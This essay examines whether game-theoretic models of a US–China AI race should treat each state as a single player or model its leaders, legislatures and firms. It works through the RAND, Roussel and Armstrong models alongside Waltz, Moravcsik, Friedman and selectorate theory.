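# Should strategic models of AI competition include domestic actors?

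## How AI races are modelled with each state as a single player

Strategic models of AI competition describe mathematically how rivals decide how fast to develop advanced artificial intelligence and how much safety to give up for speed. The models use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers have built them since at least 2013, and use many of the recent ones to study when the United States and China would race and when they might hold back or agree on limits.

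Most models of international AI competition treat each country as one player with one set of goals. Real countries contain leaders who face elections, legislatures that can refuse a treaty, and companies that own the computers and employ the AI researchers. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether a theory needs to include these domestic actors. Structural theorists leave out internal politics and explain what states do mainly by their international situation, above all their relative power. Domestic-politics theorists, mainly liberal theorists of international relations, start from the interests and institutions inside each state. The dispute now has some practical importance because researchers base advice about AI treaties and pauses on models with only two players.

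### What such a model contains

A game-theoretic model has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that show how good each combination of choices is for each player. Solving the model usually means finding its equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, so finding the equilibria does not determine which shop they end up in.

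Two kinds of game are common in the literature on AI races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a coordination game, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. A threshold is the parameter value at which a model's predicted outcome switches, for example from certain racing to possible restraint.

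A unitary actor is a state modelled as a single decision-maker with one consistent set of goals. The model assumes that the country ranks all outcomes in one order, so whatever harms the country also counts as a harm to whoever decides. It also assumes that no second body can veto or reverse the decision, and that companies and agencies carry it out. If the model runs over several periods, the player that makes a threat in the first period must still be the same player, with the same goals, when the time comes to carry it out. Few modellers would say this describes any government. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known structural theorist, defended it as a simplification that a theory of international politics needs. Domestic actors are the people and bodies that the assumption treats as one player: a leader, a legislature, an agency, a firm or the voters, each with its own goals and some influence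 on policy.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The approach appears in its simplest form in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit policy research institution. The paper models a race between two identical countries to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace. A country that accelerates shifts resources away from reducing risks.

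Exactly one country then develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, the value of adopting a technology that someone else built. The difference A − B is the first-mover advantage. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The parameter c is the added danger of acceleration from misuse, loss of control over the AI, or instability between great powers. If either country accelerates, c is subtracted from both countries' payoffs, even if the baseline country comes first.

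Each country's expected payoff is an average of A and B, weighted by its chance of coming first, minus c if at least one country has accelerated. The table gives the four cases, using A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3 as illustrative numbers.

| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff to this country | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
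| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is restrained, a country gets 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by restraining itself. If its rival accelerates, it gets 5 by accelerating and 3.4 by restraining itself. Accelerating is better in both cases, so both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although both would get 6 under mutual restraint.

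The general condition comes from writing out the same comparisons in symbols. A country with a cautious rival gains from accelerating if

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B.

Collecting the terms in A and B on the left gives

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose two evenly matched countries each choose whether to accelerate. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, and acceleration by either or both countries imposes an expected harm c on each. A country gains by accelerating alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where the left side is the improvement in its odds multiplied by the advantage of coming first. If its rival accelerates, it does better to accelerate too when 0.5A + 0.5B − c > xA + (1 − x)B − c. The c cancels, so this holds whenever x is below one half and A is greater than B. Both countries prefer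 mutual restraint to mutual racing as long as c is positive. Under these assumptions, the game is a prisoner's dilemma exactly when the first inequality holds.

In the example, the left side gives a threshold of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c rises to 2, the best response to a cautious rival becomes restraint, which yields 6, while acceleration yields 5.6. The best response to an accelerating rival is still to accelerate, which yields 4, while restraint yields 2.4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. A lower first-mover advantage would have the same effect as a higher danger. If the second country received 8 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and restraint would be stable even at c = 1.

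Even when mutual restraint is stable, a country may need to be very confident that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, restraint has the higher expected payoff only if q exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. That threshold is 1.6/2, or 80 percent, when c = 2, and it falls to 20 percent when c = 8. This is why Abraham and colleagues attach so much importance to verification, which would let each side check what the other is doing. In their model, no value of c, however large, makes restraint the best reply to a rival that is already accelerating.

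Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much bleaker conclusion from a similar cancellation. Tan models the timing of deployment in a race that is already under way, where each player takes its rival's acceleration as given. Because the catastrophe would strike both players alike, its size cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting, so a larger catastrophe deters neither player. Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to the starting point, because Abraham and colleagues model the moment before the race, when states can still choose restraint. Both models leave out domestic politics, yet they reach opposite conclusions about whether a greater danger can restrain states. Much of the disagreement among race models is likewise about timing and payoffs, and adding domestic actors would not by itself resolve it.

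Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. One strategy they examine is the "grim trigger", in which a country holds the baseline pace until its rival accelerates, then accelerates for good. Whether this sustains restraint depends on p, c, the first-mover advantage and the interim returns at each pace. If the interim returns are the same at every pace, their formulas reduce to the condition c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With the numbers above and c = 1, restraint holds once p is greater than 0.375, although the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates first has better odds than its rival for only one round, and AGI arrives in that round with probability 1 − p. Both countries accelerate from then on, so it bears the cost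 c whenever AGI arrives. Higher interim returns for a country that accelerates alone would make restraint harder to sustain.

The repeated game depends more on the assumption that each state is a single player than the single-round game does. A threat to accelerate forever deters only if the government that must carry it out, perhaps several elections later, still has the goals of the government that made it.

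The model deals with companies in much the same way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that states, firms and researchers run several overlapping races, but in the model "we assume that countries guide these choices". A government picks a pace and its companies follow. One extension they leave to future work is a game with more players, including private firms and additional states. Omitting companies doesn't matter for a country whose government does set the pace of its laboratories, but the model applies the same formula to countries whose governments lack that control.

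### When a pause pays even against a racing rival

Roussel and colleagues ask a related question about a more distant technology, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Critics of a moratorium on ASI argue that it goes against each state's self-interest, because a state that stops lets one that continues win. Roussel and colleagues aim to show that whether a moratorium goes against a state's self-interest depends on the numerical values used in the model.

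One of the two states, the Frontrunner, leads the other, the Laggard, by a capability gap, Δ, which combines computing power, research progress and wealth. Each state either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). If control over the ASI fails, both states suffer damage C, which may be greater than 1, so the gap between defeat and catastrophe can be larger than the gap between victory and defeat. The fourth variable, σ, is technological uncertainty. A slight lead in capability almost guarantees victory when σ is small, but the Laggard has a real chance when σ is large.

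In this model, a state that pauses halts temporarily to maximise safety. It can still win, and if it does, there is no risk of catastrophe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers. The danger therefore depends on who wins, and a state that pauses while its rival races still lowers the risk of catastrophe because it might win. In the RAND model, by contrast, one country's acceleration brings the full harm on both, whatever the other does. Because of this one difference in payoffs, a pause can be worth keeping here even when the rival races, which the RAND model rules out.

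Each state therefore has two thresholds for C. Write s for the safety level of a racing state (0.85), L for a state's chance of losing when both follow the same policy, and b for the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] (1 − e^(−b)) L − 1,

and it prefers to pause against a racing rival when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] (e^b − 1) L − 1.

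For two equally strong states in a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A state will keep to a mutual pause once it regards loss of control as about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but it will pause alone only if it regards loss of control as about 8.9 times as bad.

The combinations of these thresholds produce four predicted outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

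- In **Preemption** the only equilibrium is a race. With the numbers just given, this holds for C below 1.6.
- In **Trust** a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, so the states face a coordination game. This is the range between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In **Safe Harmony** both states find it rational to pause. Equal states reach it when C is above 8.9.
- In **Subversion** the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races.

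Subversion requires a gap between the two sides. Suppose Δ is 0.2, which gives the Frontrunner an 88 percent chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and C is 2. The Frontrunner prefers to pause whatever the Laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and has much to lose from an accident. The Laggard would join the pause only if C were about 3.6 or more, so here it races for a small chance of winning.

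A smaller winner's advantage favours restraint. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also favours restraint, and more strongly for the state that would have to pause alone. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all, which seems a stretch because their formulas always produce a winner.

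The outcome then depends on how large C is, or how large states believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which a majority of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume.

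Much of the evidence concerns scientists and voters, but the model has only one C for each country, which leaves it unclear whose C it is. In October 2026 the American president turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A modeller with a single American player can fit that refusal only by adjusting the country's parameters, for example by giving it a lower C than the polls suggest, or a greater fear of losing. A modeller who treats the president and the public as separate actors could also explain it by a difference between them. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limitations. "We treat nations themselves as rational actors," they write, and they note that an American governing party also plays for re-election every four years, which may reward short-term decisions at odds with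 the country's long-term interest. But they warn that each added complication can make a model more opaque and less widely applicable, which is an argument for parsimony, or explaining as much as possible with as few actors, variables and parameters as possible.

### Earlier models and the players in them

Both models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which the players are "teams" that can be companies or countries. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses how much speed to sacrifice for safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner causes a disaster with a probability that rises as its safety falls. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en),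 or zero if that is negative. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities.

Under the formula, an analyst who counts two countries as the players gets a different level of risk from one who counts the five companies inside them, even if nothing else in the model differs.

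Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race between two states in which luck affects who wins. The less luck matters, the more "decisive" the race, and in a highly decisive race a small lead makes victory very likely. They found that when states know each other's capabilities, some see that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile, while others see that they are nearly level and are tempted to cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, so this knowledge is not always harmful.

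Emery-Xu and colleagues also distinguish democracies from autocracies, assuming that democracies weigh a disaster more heavily. They find that races involving autocracies are more dangerous, partly because a democracy lowers its own safety level in response to an autocratic rival's low level. This version still has two players. Domestic politics changes a number in a state's payoffs, but no voter, legislature or leader makes a choice. If domestic politics never does more than this, a model that treats each state as a single player can account for it.

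In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) openly adopt the structural theorists' assumption that states are rational and put survival first. They do so because people who argue that America must race to ASI also assume this, and they use it to argue against racing. A technology powerful enough to overturn the military balance would give rivals a reason to attack the project before its completion, would be ruinous if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. So each state should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects the other to race, which makes the situation a coordination game (they call it a trust dilemma). In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a state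 sees a little more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back, whereas the RAND example with c = 2 required 80 percent. Agreement therefore looks much easier to reach in Katzke and Futerman's game, although both are coordination games.

Their third danger, the concentration of power inside the United States, is hard to reconcile with their assumption that each state is a single player. They count it as a loss to the United States, and it may well be one for the country as a whole. But the company, project leader or security officials who would hold that power might not see it as a loss, and a unitary model cannot represent their view.

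Newer work takes the same form. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. It adds the possibility of new weapons and preemptive strikes, which make matters worse, and then accumulating existential risks, which could create conditions for cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. When the hazard of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not; at intermediate levels, both are possible; when it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Nothing in the equations identifies a player as a firm, but applying them to countries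 assumes that a country weighs profit, danger and delay as consistently as a single company would. Some models, such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), leave out countries and make the AI laboratories the players.

To include domestic actors, a modeller has to relax, or drop, the simplifying assumption that each state is a single player. The many possible additions include a leader with private stakes in the outcome, a legislature that must approve a treaty, and a company that ignores the official pace. Any of them would make the model more realistic and harder to solve, but some might only change the value of a number already in the single-player version. Which added actors change what such models predict about racing, restraint or agreement?

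## The case for keeping the state a single player

Waltz took his defence of the single-player state from economics. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he compared states to firms and the international system to a market. An economist can explain why prices fall when new sellers enter a market without knowing how each firm makes decisions. The economist treats every firm as a single actor that seeks profit, and competition explains why firms with very different owners and habits end up charging similar prices. Waltz treated states the same way. No government stands above states to protect them, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy, so each state has to see to its own security. One state's position differs from another's mainly in its share of power.

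Structural realism assumes that states are unitary actors whose only motive is survival. It aims to explain why "states similarly placed behave similarly despite their internal differences", as Waltz put it in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996). A structural theorist would therefore expect the United States and China to act much alike in a close AI race that no outside authority can stop, even though the United States holds contested elections and a single party rules China.

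Waltz left it to a theory of foreign policy, which deals with what goes on inside governments, to explain why similarly placed states behave differently. He had written a book of that kind, *Foreign Policy and Democratic Politics* (1967), on why American and British policy differed. In his 1996 article, he replied to the political scientist Colin Elman, who had asked whether theories like Waltz's could also explain the policies of particular states. Waltz answered that his could do so only occasionally, if at all. He added that nobody thinks an analyst of foreign policy can ignore domestic politics. A theory contains very little, so an analyst applying it to a case needs a great deal of other information and judgement.

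Waltz argued in 1979 that international politics could "very easily" be explained without also explaining foreign policy, just as economists had a theory of markets without a theory of the firm. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Ronald Coase had asked in 1937 why some business takes place inside firms and some between them, and Oliver Williamson shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on that question. Economists can still study pricing without looking inside the firm, but they have to look inside it to explain why a company buys its supplier.

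The number of sellers in a market also affects how much a firm's internal workings matter. When there are very many, a firm has to do what the market requires or go out of business, so its internal workings make no difference. In an oligopoly, which has only a few sellers, each firm has some freedom to choose what it does, and economists can say useful things about what will happen but "nothing for sure". Waltz wrote that his theory resembles oligopoly theory, and that the study of oligopoly made economists need theories of the firm. A race between two states has the fewest competitors possible. Waltz also conceded that a theory of international politics can explain what states do only when outside pressure outweighs their internal dispositions, "which seldom happens".

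Anyone who defends single-player models of AI on Waltz's grounds therefore has to argue that an AI race is one of the exceptions. The RAND model gives a rough idea of what that would take. With a first-mover advantage of 8 and a danger of 1, a country facing a cautious rival gains only 0.6 by accelerating, so a domestic political loss slightly above 0.6 would stop it. If the first-mover advantage were 80, the gain would be 15, and few domestic opponents could impose a loss that large. People who believe the loser of the race will be at the winner's mercy have a good reason to leave domestic politics out, though that reason is weaker if the loser can adopt the technology soon afterwards.

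### Why modellers prefer fewer players

Waltz held that a theory succeeds by its power to explain, and did not value parsimony for its own sake. Modellers have more practical reasons to limit the number of players, the first being that a larger game may be too hard to solve. A game between two countries with two choices each has four outcomes. Each country attaches a payoff to each outcome, so the modeller must supply eight numbers, which Abraham and colleagues reduce to four parameters. If the modeller divides each country into a leader, a legislature and a firm, again with two choices each, the game has six players, 64 outcomes and 384 payoffs. A computer can search that game for equilibria, but somebody still has to choose the payoffs, and the solution no longer fits in one line that a reader can check.

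Private information makes it even harder to model several domestic actors. Suppose each actor may be either willing or unwilling to slow down, and foreigners cannot tell which. If the country is a single player, one probability describes a rival's beliefs about it. With three such actors, there are eight possible combinations, and the rival needs seven probabilities. A president's promise then also gives the rival some evidence about what the legislature will tolerate, but how much depends on what the rival thinks a president with a less willing legislature would have promised. Games like this often have many equilibria, and modellers need further assumptions to choose among them.

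The result can also depend on who makes the proposal. Suppose a country's AI policy can lie anywhere from 0, a complete pause, to 10, an all-out race, and is now at 10. The legislature would most like 3 and the president 6, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to its own ideal. If the president makes one proposal that the legislature can only accept or reject, the president proposes 6, and the legislature accepts because 6 is closer to 3 than 10 is. If the legislature makes the proposal and the president can only sign or veto it, the legislature proposes 3, and the president signs because 3 is slightly closer to 6 than 10 is. The same actors with the same goals therefore settle on a moderate pace when the president proposes and on a policy not far from a pause when the legislature does.

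The American constitution settles some questions about who proposes and who can refuse, so a modeller can look up the answers. An outsider would often have to guess them for the Chinese leadership. Models that treat the state as a single player also depend on timing, as the disagreement between Tan and RAND showed, but they have fewer moves to put in order.

Roussel and colleagues simplify their moratorium model in several ways for similar reasons. They include only two players because, they argue, the computing power and talent needed for superintelligence are so concentrated. Each state can only race or pause because governments choose between coarse options. They list seven assumptions that later work could change, including the number of countries, the number of policies, the single round of play, and the absence of games among actors within each country.

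Roussel and colleagues warn that additions make a model more opaque, which roughly means that a reader can no longer tell which assumption produced the result. Such a model also applies less widely, because a detail that fits one country may not fit another. For example, a four-year presidential cycle belongs in a model of the United States but has no counterpart in China. But the warning applies to a third country or a third policy as much as to a legislature, so it gives no special reason to exclude domestic actors. For two of their extensions, they predict the direction of the effect, with more countries making a moratorium harder to sustain and more uncertainty about who is ahead making it easier. They make no such prediction for domestic actors, which leaves open whether the omission is harmless.

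### Results that survive a change of government

The RAND model's condition for racing applies to any two evenly matched countries, whoever governs them, because it does not refer to domestic institutions such as Congress or the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's senior leadership. A model based on the wishes of a particular president, Senate majority and set of technology executives would need rebuilding after an election or a change of chief executive. Someone designing a treaty to last for decades has good reason to prefer a result that does not depend on those people's wishes.

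However, a formula can still apply after a change of government, even if its prediction changes. If new leaders in both countries think acceleration is twice as dangerous as their predecessors did, the RAND example changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game under the same formula.

A structural theorist could reply that the danger is a fact about the technology, and that any competent government will eventually estimate it at about the same level. This reply is awkward for Roussel and colleagues, who treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity in their equations but argue that states act on their perception of it. If perceptions differ from one government to the next, an analyst needs to know who governs to choose the value for that harm.

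Waltz would probably have found most models of AI races not structural enough. Elman had cited as an improvement Stephen Walt's idea that states form alliances in response to threats, not power alone. Waltz objected that threats and motives are facts about particular states, so adding them makes a different theory. The same objection applies to the "enmity" in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and to the winner's advantage in the moratorium model, which partly measures hostility. Each model keeps the state as a single player but represents some of its internal character as a number. This makes the models less general, because the modeller has to know how hostile the two states are.

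### Too many explanations and too little data

A model with many domestic actors can become impossible to refute if the analyst decides afterwards which actor prevailed. Suppose a country races for two years, pauses for one, and races again. A single-player model with fixed payoffs can explain the pause only by a change in the country's situation, such as a wider lead over its rival, and an analyst can check whether the lead did widen. If the model includes a leader, a legislature and a firm, the analyst can say that the leader wanted to race, that the legislature got its way in the third year, and that the firm then won the argument. Had the country paused for all four years, the analyst could have said that the legislature prevailed throughout.

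Waltz also objected to adding whatever a theory leaves out. He argued that a new element needs a definite place in the theory, with some account of how it works together with the rest, and he thought nobody had managed this for domestic politics. Many scholars still added leaders' perceptions, domestic politics or the incentives of individual states to predict particular policies, and Jackson lists some of them in *Analyticism*. Waltz had advised against this because he feared that mixing the two kinds of theory would leave scholars with a separate explanation for every case.

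A single-player model can also be adjusted to fit any outcome. A modeller can explain each refusal to cooperate by assuming catastrophe would be less bad for that government, and each agreement by assuming it would be worse. Specifying the actors, their goals and their powers before looking at the outcome guards against this. That is easier with one player because there is less to specify, but an analyst who does it for three players is more disciplined than one who skips it for a single player.

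Specifying domestic actors' preferences in advance requires data, and for China the data are poor. American legislators vote in public, companies file reports to investors, and former officials write memoirs, but the Politburo deliberates in secret. Outsiders work from speeches, official documents, promotions and budgets, which reveal more about what the leadership decided than about who wanted something else. An analyst who is 80 percent sure of each of five independent judgements about Chinese actors has about a one in three chance of being right on all five.

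Modellers have more evidence about domestic actors in the United States than in China, so they are tempted to divide the United States into several actors and leave China as one. Such a model may make China look more decisive, or more dependable as a treaty partner, merely because it leaves out China's internal disagreements. Treating both countries as single players at least avoids that bias.

The single-player model also suffers from a lack of data. Nobody can observe how much "China" would value being first, so analysts infer it from the same speeches and budgets they use to study domestic actors. They can observe relative power somewhat better, by looking at chips, electricity, researchers and the performance of AI models. If relative power determines most of what states do, analysts' ignorance of the Politburo matters little. Otherwise, giving China a single payoff makes that ignorance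 harder to see.

### Friedman's defence of false assumptions

No government is a single mind, so a model that treats the state as one player rests on an unrealistic assumption. The classic reply to this objection comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in a 1953 essay that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

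Friedman's simplest example was the formula for the distance that an object falls from rest in a given time, s = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. People usually say that the formula assumes a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and nobody can tell from that figure alone whether it is close enough to zero for the formula to work. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if there were no air, but a feather does not. In the same way, Friedman wrote, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and firms behave as if they had calculated their most profitable output, although few managers do the calculation.

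By this reasoning, a government full of quarrelling ministries may still choose as if it were one person weighing the national interest. If the single-player model predicts its choices, we can ignore the quarrels, just as we can ignore the air's effect on the ball. But Friedman added that when a fuller theory predicts better, we have to weigh the gain in accuracy against the extra effort of using it. He also held that the circumstances in which a simple formula works are part of the theory, so its supporters have to specify them. For AI races, they would have to specify which governments, and which of their decisions, the single-player model predicts well.

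Economists and philosophers have argued about Friedman's essay ever since, partly because people can take different things from it. According to Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, it mixes ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can assemble several positions. In the best-known objection, *Why Look Under the Hood?* (2012), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman compares Friedman's reader to someone buying a used car, who wants it to drive safely, economically and comfortably. A road test would be enough if the buyer could test the car on every road it will ever travel. Since nobody can, looking at the engine gives evidence about how the car will perform in conditions the test didn't include. People likewise use theories in new circumstances, where the assumptions are some of the best evidence about whether a theory will keep working.

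Hausman's objection is especially serious for models of AI races. Friedman could point to many successful applications of the idea that firms maximise profit. No race to AGI has finished, so there are no past results for checking the RAND formula or the moratorium thresholds. Researchers have scored models of other political decisions against later events, but AI is a new circumstance, so those scores may not carry over. Until there are results from AI races, the "as if" argument is a reason to test the single-player model, but it cannot show that the model is accurate.

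### Whether competition makes states act as one

Friedman also explained why firms might behave as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers were thinking. Firms that happen to make profitable choices grow, while the others lose money and eventually close. Waltz described markets in the same way, and a structural theorist could defend the unitary actor by arguing that states that fail to act coherently in their own interest do badly, so most of the states that survive are coherent ones.

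Selection cannot explain why states would act as single players, because too few states are eliminated. The political scientist James Fearon, reviewing theories of foreign policy in 1998, pointed out that few states have disappeared. New firms close in large numbers every year, while the conquest of an entire recognised state has been rare since 1945. A state with a badly divided government can make poor decisions for decades and still survive.

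Waltz also relied on imitation, expecting rival states to copy the military innovations of the most capable among them, much as firms copy a better product. This mechanism can work even if no state is destroyed, and it fits AI fairly well, since governments and companies watch each other's methods closely. But copying a rival's data centres or training techniques does not make a president and a legislature agree on how fast to go, so two countries' programmes can look alike while each country remains divided.

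Fearon's other objection is that anarchy does not by itself imply that states value survival. The absence of a world government is a fact about states' surroundings, so the theorist has to make a separate assumption about what states want. That assumption is reasonable for most governments most of the time, but there are exceptions. In August 1990 East Germany's parliament voted for the country to join West Germany, which ended its existence as a state.

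Waltz openly lists the survival motive among his assumptions, so Fearon's objection does not expose a contradiction. It does limit how much of the explanation can come from the international situation. Assuming that a state puts survival first means assuming that its leaders rank the state's survival above staying in office, enriching their allies or serving an ideology. That is a claim about domestic politics, and it may be false in some countries.

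Fearon granted that a structural theory with very few elements would be an achievement if it were often right, and it gives other scholars a useful baseline. An analyst can first work out what two unitary states would do, then add a legislature or a firm and see whether the answer changes.

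## The case for modelling the actors inside the state

Andrew Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), the best-known modern statement of liberal theory, argues that it is a mistake to work out what two unitary states would do before adding domestic politics. Predicting what a state will do requires knowing what it wants, and what it wants comes largely from its own society. The RAND formula, for example, gives no prediction until someone supplies numbers for the first-mover advantage and the danger. A liberal theorist asks who in the country assigns those values to coming first and to an accident, and why the government listens to them.

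Moravcsik also thinks that the usual practice of considering relative power before domestic interests is biased. Both can often explain the same policy. An analyst who always tries power first will credit it with every such case, and consider domestic interests only when power fails to explain a decision.

### Whose goals a state pursues

Moravcsik starts from three assumptions. The first is that the basic actors in world politics are individuals and private groups, who want different things. The second is that each state represents some part of its society, and officials define the state's goals on behalf of that part. No government represents everyone equally, and coalitions of groups can capture a government and later lose it. The third is that what a state does depends on how its goals fit with those of other states.

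The theory depends on distinguishing a state's preferences from its strategies. Its preferences are how it ranks final outcomes, regardless of what other states do, while its strategies are the means it chooses in response to other states. A country that raises military spending because its rival has done so has changed its strategy, but if it does so because a new ruling elite wants to expand its territory, its preferences have changed. Similarly, a government might speed up its AI programme to keep up with a rival, or because a coalition that wants to dominate the technology has come to power.

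Waltz objected that results in international politics seldom match anyone's intentions, so studying intentions explains little. Moravcsik replies that liberal theory does not expect states to get what they want. Each state has to reckon with the preferences of the others, which it cannot control any more than it can control their power. He cites Vietnam and Afghanistan as wars in which a weaker side did well because it cared more about the outcome.

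Waltz's other defence was that international politics and foreign policy need separate theories. Kaarbo (2015), in *The Domestic and Decisionmaking Turn in IR Theory*, answers that some international theory is about more than general patterns across the whole system. That answer is particularly apt for AI, because whether Washington and Beijing will pause is much closer to the kind of question Waltz did not try to answer, "why state X made a certain move last Tuesday", than to a question about the balance of power over centuries.

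### Leaders and the people who keep them in office

Selectorate theory describes more precisely which people a government serves. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that every leader wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support can keep the leader in office. Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods such as monopolies and kickbacks, which go only to supporters. They keep whatever they don't spend.

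Suppose a leader has $1,000, enough to pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the winning coalition has 10 members, the leader can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. Members prefer the money only when there are fewer than 50 of them. A leader who needs only 10 supporters therefore does better by paying them, even if the country has 1,000 people and the public good would be worth $20,000 in total.

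The size of the selectorate also affects how much a leader must give supporters to keep them loyal. A supporter who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the new coalition. In the model's equilibrium, the chance of getting one is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a coalition of 10 is drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1 percent, so its members will stay loyal to a leader who gives them rather little.

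Preventing an AI catastrophe is a public good, whereas government contracts and exemptions from safety rules can be private ones. This suggests that leaders who depend on small coalitions will be more careless about safety. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also count national security as a public good, and a leader who answers to many people might try to provide it by winning the race. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) found that democratic leaders are more inclined than autocrats to put extra resources into a war effort, because their political survival depends on winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that democracies weigh an AI disaster more heavily, which makes them more cautious. Selectorate theory supports that assumption only if voters would punish an accident more severely than losing the race.

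The theory is also an imperfect fit for American technology policy because it gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, while a company has no vote but may have a great deal of money.

### Whether China and the United States want the same thing

The RAND model gives both countries identical payoffs. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, doubts that they are even on the same path. He divides the competition into several domains, including the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the spread of each country's technology abroad, and the use of AI in factories, robots and weapons. A lead in one domain does not guarantee a lead in another. By his figures, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but Chinese companies could still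 lead in spreading cheaper models and putting AI into machines. He expects an "asymmetric" division of leadership with no clear winner. Kahl and Mitre had counted at least five separate races in an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

Chinese policy documents give this view some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing also has not moved to pool the country's computing power, although a state-led AGI project would probably require it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) likewise describes the Chinese government as treating AI as infrastructure to deploy across the economy.

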